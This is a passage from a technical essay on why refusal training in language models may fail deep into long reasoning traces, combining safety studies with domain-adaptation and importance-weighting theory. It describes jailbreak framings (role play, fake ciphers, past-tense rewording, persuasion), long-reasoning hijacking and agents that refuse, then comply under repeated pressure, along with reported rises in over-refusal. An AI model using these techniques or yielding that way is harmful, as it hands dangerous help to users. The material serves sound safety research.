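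Forced budgets are an imperfect substitute for natural reasoning, because a trace that resumes after an inserted "Wait" may differ from one the model would have continued by itself. A flat average could also hide prompts that moved in opposite directions. Still, the budgets extend well past the length of the public safety examples, so the flat result is evidence against a large general decline.

More reasoning helps more clearly when the model must infer the harmful aim. In Fu and colleagues' test, raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its safe response rate on such prompts from 72% to 92% with no added text. At 64,000 tokens, the rate was 12% at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. The longer prompt therefore lowered the rate by 60 percentage points at low effort and by 29 at high effort.

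The traces suggest that this is because longer reasoning gives the model a better chance to notice a harmful aim. For GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens, the share of responses that were unsafe because the model had not recognised the harm fell from 72.7% at low effort to 13.0% at high effort. But the high-effort traces averaged only 3,884 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens of English, so the experiment provides little evidence about behaviour many thousands of tokens into a trace.

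Reasoning can also work against refusal: *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that long harmless reasoning can lower it.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning protects a model more when the components of an attacked input resemble its training data. They tested models that read images, using pictures altered to make the model repeat an insult. Adding an instruction to ignore text in the picture made the attack much harder on a model trained extensively on altered images, but slightly easier on a model without that training. Longer reasoning gave another model little protection until the researchers trained its image component on altered pictures. If the same holds for text, a model can't rely on reasoning to fill every gap in its safety training. But an altered picture is unfamiliar in a different way from a long reasoning trace,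 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Coverage gap or general weakness?

A failure to refuse points to a gap in safety training if the model understands the situation and would refuse the same aim in a familiar form, but helps when the form is unlike its safety examples. If the model also loses track of harmless instructions in texts of the same length, the problem is a more general weakness with long texts, and more refusal examples may do little to fix it.

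By this standard, Shen and colleagues found a general weakness. Safety fine-tuning can't teach a model in advance that a particular user wants a backup of a particular file. The models also usually followed a user's condition when the user repeated it. For Qwen3.5-4B, storing such conditions and putting the relevant ones back into the current request cut unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3% without retraining. Adding an automatic check of each action before it took effect cut them to 1.9%. GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions with both measures.

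The failures on inferred aims look more like a coverage gap, but mainly in the kinds of request that safety training covers, since they were already common with no added text. Fu and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after safety training with STAR-1 and with SafePath. Both raised the safe response rate on plain requests from 72% to 100%. On inferred aims, the average rose from 34% to 55% with STAR-1 and to 82% with SafePath. Over-refusal also rose, from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and to 41.2% with SafePath. So the training carried over only partly to inferred aims, and some of the improvement there may reflect a general reluctance to help.

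The further decline when Fu and colleagues added unrelated text is harder to classify. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b could still piece together harmless aims at least 95% of the time, but its safe response rate on harmful ones fell from 89% to 48%. That looks like a gap in safety training rather than general ability. However, GPT-oss-120b recovered much of its loss with more reasoning effort, so a model may have learned the right response but fail to check for harm while combining information. Training on long examples or raising the default reasoning effort could help models check more consistently.

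A coverage gap may also explain the cases in *BLINDSPOT* where an agent first refused and later complied. Public safety datasets such as STAR-1 and SafeChain pair one prompt with one response, so they contain no examples of a user arguing with a refusal over several turns. To test this explanation, researchers could give an agent a harmless rule, such as using a particular file format, and apply the same pressure. If the agent abandoned that rule just as often, the problem would be a general tendency to yield to pressure.

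The corresponding experiment for long reasoning would present a plainly harmful step after thousands of tokens of the model's own ordinary work, and a harmless instruction at the same point in a matched run. If the model refused the harmful step less often as the text got longer, but its rate of following the harmless instruction did not drop similarly, that would be strong evidence that safety training fails to cover points deep into the reasoning.

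## What do domain adaptation bounds say about the gap?

Nobody can test a model at every deep state it might reach, so it would be useful to have a guarantee that good behaviour on short states carries over to deep ones. Domain adaptation is the part of learning theory concerned with such guarantees, for a learner that trains on labelled examples from a source distribution and then works on a target distribution. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the standard result, an upper limit on the learner's error on the target distribution. For a model that trains on short texts and then reasons at length, this limit is too high to guarantee anything, but that doesn't mean the model will fail.

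### The bound and its proof

To apply the result, reduce the model's behaviour at each state to one decision, refuse or help. A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that makes this decision for every state, and the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ contains all the rules the learner could end up with. The losses $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ are then simply the shares of wrong decisions in training and in use. For every $h$ in the class,

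$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S, p_T) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the error that an ordinary test measures. The second is half the HΔH divergence, defined as

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S, p_T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big| \Pr_{s \sim p_S}[h(s) \neq h'(s)] - \Pr_{s \sim p_T}[h(s) \neq h'(s)] \Big|.$$

Two rules from the class can disagree at different rates in training and in use. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of rules, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. A developer can estimate it from the states alone, without knowing the right response to any of them.

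The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest value of $R_S(h) + R_T(h)$ that any single rule in the class can reach. If it is large, no rule in the class does well in both settings. Estimating $\lambda$ usually requires some correct labels from the target, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*.

The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$.

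1. Wherever $h$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus the frequency with which they disagree in use.
2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree in use at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ more often than in training.
3. In training, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$ of the time.

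Adding these up gives the bound, because $R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*) = \lambda$.

A developer who has only samples of states must add a term for sampling error. With $m$ states from each distribution and confidence $1 - \delta$, it is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v \ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For a million states, 95% confidence and a VC dimension of 1,000, the term is already 0.68. Networks with billions of parameters generally have far larger VC dimensions, so for them this version of the bound would be useless even if training and use were identical.

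### Short and deep states

Return to the developer whose safety examples end at 400 tokens, whose model fails on 0.5% of test cases, and whose users' requests are all settled 10,000 tokens into a trace. Assume unlimited samples, so that only the three main terms matter. The class of rules that a large network can represent surely includes both the safe rule and the "saferous" one, which decides correctly up to 400 tokens and wrongly beyond. These two rules never disagree in training and always disagree in use. Half the divergence is therefore 1, and the bound is

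$$R_T(h) \le 0.005 + 1 + \lambda.$$

No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The same happens whenever the class can perfectly tell short states from deep ones, as it can when it contains one rule that always helps and another that helps at short states and refuses at deep ones.

If only 30% of requests are settled at deep states and the rest resemble those in training, half the divergence is 0.3 and the limit is 30.5% plus $\lambda$. The arithmetic in the first section gave a maximum of 30.35% for the same case. So the theorem gives no tighter a limit than assuming that the model fails at every deep state.

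Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate the divergence. Their method is to label each state as coming from training or use, then find the classifier that best tells the two groups apart. The candidates are the classifiers that mark where two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. If the best one mislabels a share $e$ of each group, half the divergence is $1 - 2e$. The table assumes a training error of 0.5% and a $\lambda$ of 1%.

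| States mislabelled by origin | Half the divergence | Limit on error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 101.5% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 81.5% |
| 30% | 0.40 | 41.5% |
| 45% | 0.10 | 11.5% |
| 49% | 0.02 | 3.5% |

The guarantee is therefore useful only if functions in the hypothesis class can barely distinguish training from use. States of 400 and 10,000 tokens probably belong in the top row, since a transformer has access to each token's position.

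A smaller class of rules would lower the divergence. A class with only two rules, "always refuse" and "always help", has zero divergence between any two distributions, but its $\lambda$ is large because both rules make many errors. Fine-tuning may reach only a small part of what a network can represent, and if that part contained no rules that depend on length, the bound could become informative. But the developer is trying to find out whether fine-tuning avoids such rules, so they cannot assume that it does.

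For a large network, $\lambda$ is probably small if the right response is clear, but it may not be clear in the middle of a trace. Suppose expert graders split evenly between refusing and helping on a tenth of deep states. Any rule then disagrees with half the graders on those states, so its error across all deep states is at least 5%, and $\lambda$ is at least 5% too.

### Why an empty bound does not predict failure

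The safe rule makes no errors at any depth, yet its bound is at least 100%. This is because the divergence depends on the worst pair of rules in the class, even if no realistic training run would produce that pair. The theorem does not account for how the learner chooses among rules that fit the training data equally well.

A learner can also fail completely when the divergence is large. In an example from Redko and colleagues' survey, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "no" between 0.97 and 0.99 and "yes" everywhere else. The learner can only choose a threshold, answering "yes" below it and "no" above. Training inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, while inputs in use all lie above 0.99. The best threshold for the training data is 0.97, which is wrong on 1% of training inputs and on every input in use. A threshold of 1 would have been wrong on 2% of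 training inputs and on no inputs in use.

The training data in this example include the inputs that matter, but so few of them that the learner does better overall by getting them wrong. A safety dataset with 1% deep states could have the same effect if the model lacked the capacity to handle both deep and shallow states. A large network usually has that capacity, so this failure is a risk when deep states are rare in training, but not the expected result.

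Distance between distributions is also a poor measure of coverage. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) compares a problem in which the training distribution covers every input that occurs in use with one in which it misses some. A common measure of distance is smaller for the second problem, although only the first meets the conditions for reliable learning.

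For refusal, suppose all states in use are deep but only 5% of training states are, and that deep states have the same distribution in both. Half the divergence is then 0.95, so the bound on the error is over 95%. But a model that errs on 0.5% of all training states can err on at most 10% of the deep ones, since $0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1$. This much better guarantee comes from the density ratio, which is 20 here and which the bound does not use. It suggests that training on a modest share of deep examples could help more than trying to make the two distributions look alike.

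### What if the model ignored length?

A developer could also try to lower the divergence by changing what the decision depends on. A representation $\phi$ turns each state $s$ into a summary $\phi(s)$, and the rule uses only the summary. The representation is called invariant if the summaries of short and deep states have the same distribution. The divergence between the summaries is then zero, and the bound becomes $R_T \le R_S + \lambda_\phi$, where $\lambda_\phi$ is the lowest joint error of any rule that uses only the summaries.

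Johansson and colleagues prove that this can raise $\lambda$. Replacing the full states with a representation either lowers the divergence or leaves it unchanged, and either raises $\lambda$ or leaves it unchanged. The rise in $\lambda$ can't be detected without labelled states from the target.

Suppose users ask for help making chemicals, and the wording of a request doesn't show whether the product is a weapon. In the short training examples, all such requests were harmless. In use, 40% of the products are weapons, which becomes clear after several thousand tokens of the model's reasoning. A representation that keeps only the request makes training and use look identical, but it also removes the difference between weapons and harmless products. The best remaining rule is to help every time, so $\lambda_\phi$ is 0.4, whereas a rule that used the trace could have had a joint error of zero.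 The upper bound on the error falls from over 100% to about 40%, but the model now fails in 40% of cases.

A better representation would discard the token count and keep the information gained through reasoning. But a developer may be unable to tell a good representation from a bad one without labelled deep states. To adapt an example from Johansson and colleagues, suppose that every harmful request in training is worded bluntly and every harmless one mildly, while in use the reverse is true. Half of the requests are harmful in both settings, so half are also blunt in both. A representation that keeps only the wording and one that keeps only the harmfulness are then both invariant, and both allow zero training error. In use, a classifier trained on the first would get every request wrong, while one trained on the second would get every request right.

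*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which an invariant representation raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer changes from "no" to "yes" at −0.5. Inputs in use lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer changes from "yes" to "no" at 1.5. The rule "yes between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct for all of these inputs. The representation shifts both ranges so that they run from 0 to 1. The two input distributions then match exactly, but the right answer at each point in training is the opposite of the right answer in use, so any rule's two error rates add up to 1.

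They also prove a lower bound that applies more generally. Let $Y$ be the right decision and $Z$ the summary, and let $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, a relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. If the distance between the decisions is at least as large as the distance between the summaries, then

$$R_S + R_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_S^Y, p_T^Y) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_S^Z, p_T^Z)\Big)^2.$$

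To see why, suppose 45% of training states call for a refusal, about the share of harmful prompts in SafeChain, but only 1% of states in use do. If the summaries have the same distribution in both settings, the model must refuse equally often in both. The error rate in each setting is at least the difference between that refusal rate and the share of states that call for a refusal, so the two error rates add up to at least 44%. The theorem gives a minimum of only 12% for this sum. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight, but it also covers summaries whose distributions match only partly.

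*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when the mix of right answers differs between domains. This could easily happen with existing safety data. For example, Zhang and colleagues' training mix tied long reasoning to helpful answers, so forcing the summaries of long and short texts to match would make refusing harder to distinguish from helping. Giving both lengths the same share of refusals would remove this particular conflict.

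Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in digit recognition. They trained networks on one collection of images while penalising internal features that revealed which of two collections an image came from. Accuracy on the other collection rose during the first few iterations and then gradually fell, even though training accuracy kept improving. The digits occurred in different proportions in the two collections, as the theory requires.

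### When no algorithm can guarantee success

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that some of this difficulty affects every algorithm, however clever. They consider a learner that has labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. For refusal, the labelled examples would be short states with the right responses, and the unlabelled ones would be long traces that nobody has judged.

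The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation involve three assumptions: covariate shift (each state's right response stays the same), a small divergence, and a small $\lambda$. Covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough. In either case, there are distributions on which any learner, however much data it has, gets at least half of the target wrong with probability at least one half for some way of assigning the right answers. The theorems place only mild conditions on the hypothesis class.

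When the divergence is large, two worlds can have the same short examples and the same unlabelled traces, even though every deep state calls for a refusal in the first world and for help in the second. A learner that refuses at a share $r$ of deep states has an error of $1 - r$ in the first world and $r$ in the second, so its error is at least one half in one of them. Both worlds can satisfy covariate shift, and $\lambda$ can be zero in both.

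A small divergence doesn't help either when $\lambda$ is large. Suppose 200 points on a line alternate between training and use, and the right answer is "no" for every training point and "yes" for every point in use. The learner again chooses a threshold. Any two thresholds disagree on an interval that contains nearly equal numbers of each kind of point, so half the divergence is only 0.01. But the best threshold has a joint error of 0.99, and the rule that always answers "no" makes no errors in training but is wrong on every point in use.

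This example also limits another result from Zhao and colleagues, an upper bound without $\lambda$. They take the bound to mean that under covariate shift, matching the input distributions and doing well in training is enough. The alternating points meet both conditions almost perfectly, yet the learner still fails. The bound can hold only if the class also contains the correct rule, and adding that rule here would raise half the divergence to 1.

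Ben-David and Urner (2012) find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the problem can remain hard even under much stronger assumptions. In a version that Redko and colleagues describe, every state is at least half as likely in training as in use, and the states in use either all call for a refusal or all call for help. A single labelled example from use would show which. Without one, the learner has to find a labelled training state that also appears among the unlabelled states from use, which takes on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ examples when there are $N$ possible states. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50{,}000}$ texts of 10,000 tokens, far too many to expect a match by chance.

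Real learners don't need exact matches because they treat similar states alike. How much that helps depends on whether the model's measure of similarity fits the problem. Pretraining on long documents may produce a suitable measure, but the theorems don't account for such prior knowledge. They are also worst-case results, so they show that failure is possible under the stated assumptions, not how likely it is for a real model.

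Labelled deep states change the situation more directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a weighted average of the two errors, with weight $\alpha$ on the target. This average differs from the target error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda\big).$$

If half the divergence is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0, the difference is at most 50 percentage points when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 10 when $\alpha$ is 0.9. But a high weight on only a few deep examples makes the estimate noisy, so the best weight depends on how many deep examples there are.

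### One application to refusal training

*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025) uses the bound to explain why refusal training fails on unfamiliar requests. The shift that Wang, Qin and colleagues study is in the prompt, not in the depth of the state. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmful requests with direct refusals and 30,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. They tested it on ordinary harmful requests and on four unfamiliar kinds: role-play jailbreaks, requests that pretend to use a cipher, questions rephrased in the past tense, and persuasive or fictional framings.

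The model gave harmful answers to 3.5% of ordinary requests and to 45.5% to 92% of each unfamiliar kind. More training data of the same sort didn't reliably help. Compared with training on 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests, training on the larger set lowered the attack success rate from 7.5% to 3.5% on ordinary requests and from 66% to 50% on past-tense ones, but raised it by 8 to 14 percentage points on the other three kinds. This fits the bound, where better performance on the source lowers only the first term.

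To examine the second term, the researchers plotted the model's internal activity in two dimensions. Ordinary harmful requests clustered well apart from harmless ones, while unfamiliar harmful requests lay among the harmless ones. In two models whose safety training acts directly on internal activity, both kinds of harmful request were separate from the harmless ones. The researchers interpret the first pattern as a large divergence and the second as a smaller one.

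This use of the theorem is informal. They did not calculate the divergence or $\lambda$, and two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still be easy to separate using the full activity. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier work more generally for treating the link between distribution shift and AI safety as an informal analogy.

Wang, Qin and colleagues also argue that the model already had the knowledge it needed. They sampled up to 128 answers per request and counted an attack as successful only if none was safe. With 128 samples, the attack success rate on unfamiliar requests fell by 60% on average. But the test is very lenient. A model that refused a request only 5% of the time would have a $0.95^{128}$, or about 0.1%, chance of giving 128 harmful answers. The result shows that refusals were among the model's possible answers, which is weaker evidence of understanding than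 the researchers suggest.

Their remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, trains the model to reason before it answers. GPT-4o wrote the training examples under instructions to work in steps, reflect on those steps, score their safety and base the final answer on the score. The researchers kept only examples that followed the instructions and ended in a refusal, then removed the instructions from the prompts before training. The table compares attack success rates when each model gave its most likely answer.

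| Requests | 8B, direct refusal | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusal | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Role play | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

The rate fell by an average of 45 percentage points for the smaller model and 54 for the larger across the four unfamiliar kinds. Average scores on programming, mathematics and tool use rose by two to three points. After the new training, almost all harmful requests were separate from the harmless ones in the activity plots.

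Reasoning alone produced only part of this result. In a smaller experiment, training on step-by-step reasoning without the safety checks cut the attack success rate from 50% to 2.5% on cipher requests, but only from 31.5% to 30% on role play. Adding reflection and scoring lowered the role-play rate to 11%, and tying the final answer to the score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example without that last step, the model gave its own reasoning the worst possible safety score but still helped to plan a violent protest.

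The two methods that act on internal activity still did better on the hardest requests. On a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, past-tense requests succeeded 6% of the time after reasoning training and 2% with these two methods, while persuasion succeeded 26% of the time after reasoning training and at most 4% with the two methods. An attacking model that kept refining its prompts also succeeded on 68% of requests against the 8B reasoning model and 58% against the 70B. Adding an instruction to watch for harm even in fictional situations cut these rates to 14% and 4%.

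The researchers did not test harmless role play or harmless persuasive requests. If training also moved those closer to the harmful group, the divergence for harmful requests would fall while over-refusal rose, and their attack success rates would not show the rise in over-refusal.

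## Could reweighting the training data close the gap?

When 5% of the training states were deep, a density ratio of 20 gave a useful guarantee where the Ben-David bound gave none. Importance weighting uses this ratio in training, weighting each example by how common its state is in use relative to training. This would take the least work of any way to close the gap, because it needs no new examples. But it can correct the balance between short and long examples only if the dataset has both, since it can't make up for missing examples.

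### The same loss under different weights

Write $w(s) = p_T(s)/p_S(s)$ for the weight of state $s$. The loss in use is then

$$R_T(\pi) = \sum_s p_T(s)\,\ell(\pi, s) = \sum_s p_S(s)\,\frac{p_T(s)}{p_S(s)}\,\ell(\pi, s) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_S}\big[w(s)\,\ell(\pi, s)\big].$$

The middle step only multiplies and divides by $p_S(s)$. A developer who knows the weights can therefore estimate the loss in use from training examples alone. Shimodaira (2000) applied this idea to covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

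Suppose that 90% of training states are short and 10% are long, while in use 30% are short and 70% are long. Reweighting gives short states a weight of 1/3 and long ones a weight of 7. The learner has to choose between two rules.

| | Errors on short states | Errors on long states | Error in training | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 14.3% |
| Rule B | 4% | 5% | 4.1% | 4.7% |

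Ordinary training selects rule A. With weights, rule A's training error becomes $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 7 \times 20\% = 14.3\%$, which equals its error in use, so training selects rule B.

If a third rule made no errors, the learner would choose it with or without weights. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that Shimodaira found weights useful when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for the opposite case, where some setting does match. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer, the true probabilities have the lowest expected loss at every input, so they also have the lowest average loss, however common each input is. Gogolashvili and colleagues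 show that a very flexible method can still need weights if it can't represent the truth exactly.

For a large network, the main problem is probably not misspecification but choosing between rules that fit the training data equally well, such as the safe rule and the "saferous" one. Both rules have zero loss on every short example, so reweighting those examples cannot favour the safe rule.

### States that training never visits

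The derivation requires $p_S(s) > 0$ wherever $p_T(s) > 0$. If 30% of the states encountered in use never occur in training, the weights average 0.7 over the training distribution instead of 1, and the weighted loss covers only the other 70% of use. Developers often rescale weights to average 1, which would hide the missing 30%.

Developers usually have to estimate the weights. They can train a classifier to distinguish states in the training data from states that occur in use, like the classifier used to estimate the divergence in the Ben-David bound. If it learns from equal numbers of each and gives a state probability $c$ of coming from use, the estimated weight is $c/(1-c)$. For a state 10,000 tokens deep, $c$ may be almost 1 and the weight enormous, but a dataset that stops at 400 tokens has no state that deep to reweight.

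Unlabelled traces from use are enough to estimate the weights, but weighting doesn't supply the missing labels.

The support condition may be easier to meet than this suggests. A language model gives every token some probability, so if a model wrote the training examples by ordinary sampling, with no length limit or filter, any text could have appeared among them. The weights would then be finite, but they could vary too much to be useful in practice.

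### When a few examples dominate

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove a limit on how far the weighted training loss can be from the loss in use. The limit shrinks with more examples and grows with the average squared weight. As a rule of thumb, if the average squared weight is $V$, then $m$ weighted examples are worth about $m/V$ examples drawn from use. In the two-rule example, $V = 0.9 \times (1/3)^2 + 0.1 \times 7^2 = 5$, so 1,000 examples are worth about 200, which is a tolerable reduction.

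In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, the training points came from clusters that differed in position and spread from those in use. When the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as those in use, weighting worked fairly quickly. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. For normal distributions, the average squared weight is finite only if the ratio of widths is above about 0.71. Below that, a few points far from the centre can receive such large weights that they outweigh all the others combined.

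One remedy is capping the largest weights, which adds some bias. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen cap can speed up learning. In the simulation, though, capping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size worked better.

The difficulty grows much faster for long texts. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another takes about $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the target from the source. This holds when the logarithm of the weight stays fairly close to its mean, which is common in large systems.

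KL divergence adds up over tokens. Suppose each token contributes 0.01 nats, which is roughly the divergence between a 50/50 split over two words and a 57/43 split. The table treats each response as one sample. Its last column uses a formula from *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The formula assumes that the ratios at different tokens are independent.

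| Length in tokens | KL divergence | $e^{D}$ | Variance of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 nats | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 22,000 | $4 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 10,000 | 100 nats | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ | $10^{86}$ |

A developer might be able to collect 22,000 examples, but not $e^{100}$. Calculating the required number from the variance gives an even larger figure, which Chatterjee and Diaconis show is often much more than necessary.

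Even 22,000 is optimistic for 1,000 tokens. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that an estimate of an event's probability becomes reliable exactly when the number of samples is large compared with the weights of typical target cases. At 0.01 nats per token, the log weight of texts seen in use has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so about one text in six would have a weight above 1.9 million.

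A developer might not notice the problem, because the weights look less variable than they are when the sample is too small to include the rare examples with huge weights. The average weight in such a sample is usually below its true value of 1.

These results concern how accurately one can estimate an average. A model can learn the right behaviour without an accurate estimate of its loss in deployment, but it then generalises well mostly for reasons other than the reweighting.

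### Whole texts, single states and tokens

The weight of a whole response is the product of one ratio per token, and each ratio compares the token's probability in use with its probability in training. A single state needs only the ratios of the tokens already written. If the prompts are equally common in both settings, its exact weight is

$$w(s_t) = \prod_{i<t} \frac{\pi_T(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_S(y_i \mid s_i)},$$

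where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the policies that wrote the text in training and in use. Zhang, Ye and colleagues point out that ratios from later tokens add noise without correcting anything about the current one. For a state 10 tokens into a response of 10,000, leaving them out reduces the variance from about $10^{86}$ to 0.22. For a state near the end, it hardly helps, and those are the states that short safety examples miss.

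Many reinforcement learning methods use only the current token's ratio. Under the same assumptions, its variance is about 0.02 at any depth. But Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlashREINFORCE* that this corrects the choice of the next token in a stored text, while the stored texts still come from the older model. Refusal training has the opposite problem, because it needs to correct how often each state occurs.

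Token weights can still work well when the two policies are close. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) found that token-wise weights gave higher accuracy on held-out problems than a single weight per response or no weights. Hu and colleagues kept training stable for 6,000 updates by combining token weights with a filter that discards a response if the model has changed too much on it since generating it. They set the limit at an average of 0.001 to 0.01 nats per token, using a simplified measure of KL divergence. The responses came from versions of the same model only a few updates old, a far smaller gap than the one between a 400-token refusal and a long reasoning trace.

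Another way to control the weights is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product, so that the ratios don't compound with length. *VESPO* (2026) notes that this introduces a bias, because two texts with the same per-token statistics but different lengths get the same weight. For a shift that is mostly in length, this removes much of the correction.

Weights on bands of token positions are even less extreme. In the two-rule example, the largest weight was only 7 because the calculation ignored everything about a state except whether it was short or long. That calculation is exact only if long states in training resemble long states in use. A dataset could contain many long traces in which a teacher model reasons carefully towards a refusal, but none in which the model has already written half of a dangerous procedure. Weighting by position would then increase the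 influence of the careful traces without making up for the missing ones.

### Good coverage despite a large divergence

The $e^{D}$ rule can be too pessimistic, because KL divergence is an average and a few extreme texts can dominate it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, instead ask how many texts have a large density ratio. For a distribution of responses $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$, they define the coverage profile as

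$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

averaged over prompts $x$. This is the share of responses from $\pi$ that the model makes at least $N$ times rarer, so a low value means good coverage. If $\pi$ consists of good responses, a low value also means that the best of about $N$ samples from the model will usually be good.

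Two invented cases with 10,000-token responses show the difference. In the first, every token contributes 0.01 nats, for a total divergence of 100 nats. Nearly every response is more than 1,000 times rarer under the model than under $\pi$, so $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is close to 100%. In the second, the model matches $\pi$ on 99% of responses but makes each token of the remaining 1% about 2.7 times less likely. Those responses have a log ratio of 10,000, so the divergence is again about 100 nats, but $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is only 1%. Ignoring those responses in the second case would change an estimated failure rate by at most about one percentage point.

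Chen and colleagues found this kind of difference when they trained models on a graph reasoning task with responses of different lengths. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while coverage did not get worse. They also prove that maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-token training, can achieve good coverage without an explicit penalty for length. Each training response that a model makes at least $N$ times rarer than it should be lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least $\ln N$, so a model with many such responses is unlikely to fit the data best.

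Length alone therefore does not rule out good coverage. But in these results, the training data come from the same distribution $\pi$ that the model has to cover. Chen and colleagues assume that $\pi$ already includes good responses to the task, and say there is little hope otherwise. A good coverage profile on 400-token refusals implies nothing about coverage of 10,000-token texts.

We can use the same formula to compare states in use with states in training by replacing $\pi$ with $p_T$ and $\hat\pi$ with $p_S$. In the two-rule example, no state is more than 7 times rarer in training than in use, so $\mathrm{Cov}_8$ is zero. If 30% of states in use never occur in training, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at least 30% for every $N$, and adding more examples from the same source will not lower it.

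### Do large networks ignore the weights?

Even exact and moderate weights may have little effect on what a large network finally learns. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the networks favoured the class with the larger weight. After many passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on how often the networks chose each class. The same happened when the researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

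The logistic loss helps to explain why. For an example that the model classifies correctly with a large margin $z$, the loss is close to $e^{-z}$. Multiplying by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)},$$

so a weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. Once the network separates the training classes, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing every margin, and a fixed difference of 4.6 matters less and less.

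Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the failure of importance weighting to the exponential tail of the loss. They propose a loss that falls like $1/z^{\alpha}$ for large margins $z$. Multiplying this loss by a weight $w$ has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, which still matters when margins are large. For a simplified linear problem with very unequal classes, they prove that the new loss can bring the error close to zero, while the usual solution has an error rate of at least 1/8. On image datasets, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted cross-entropy.

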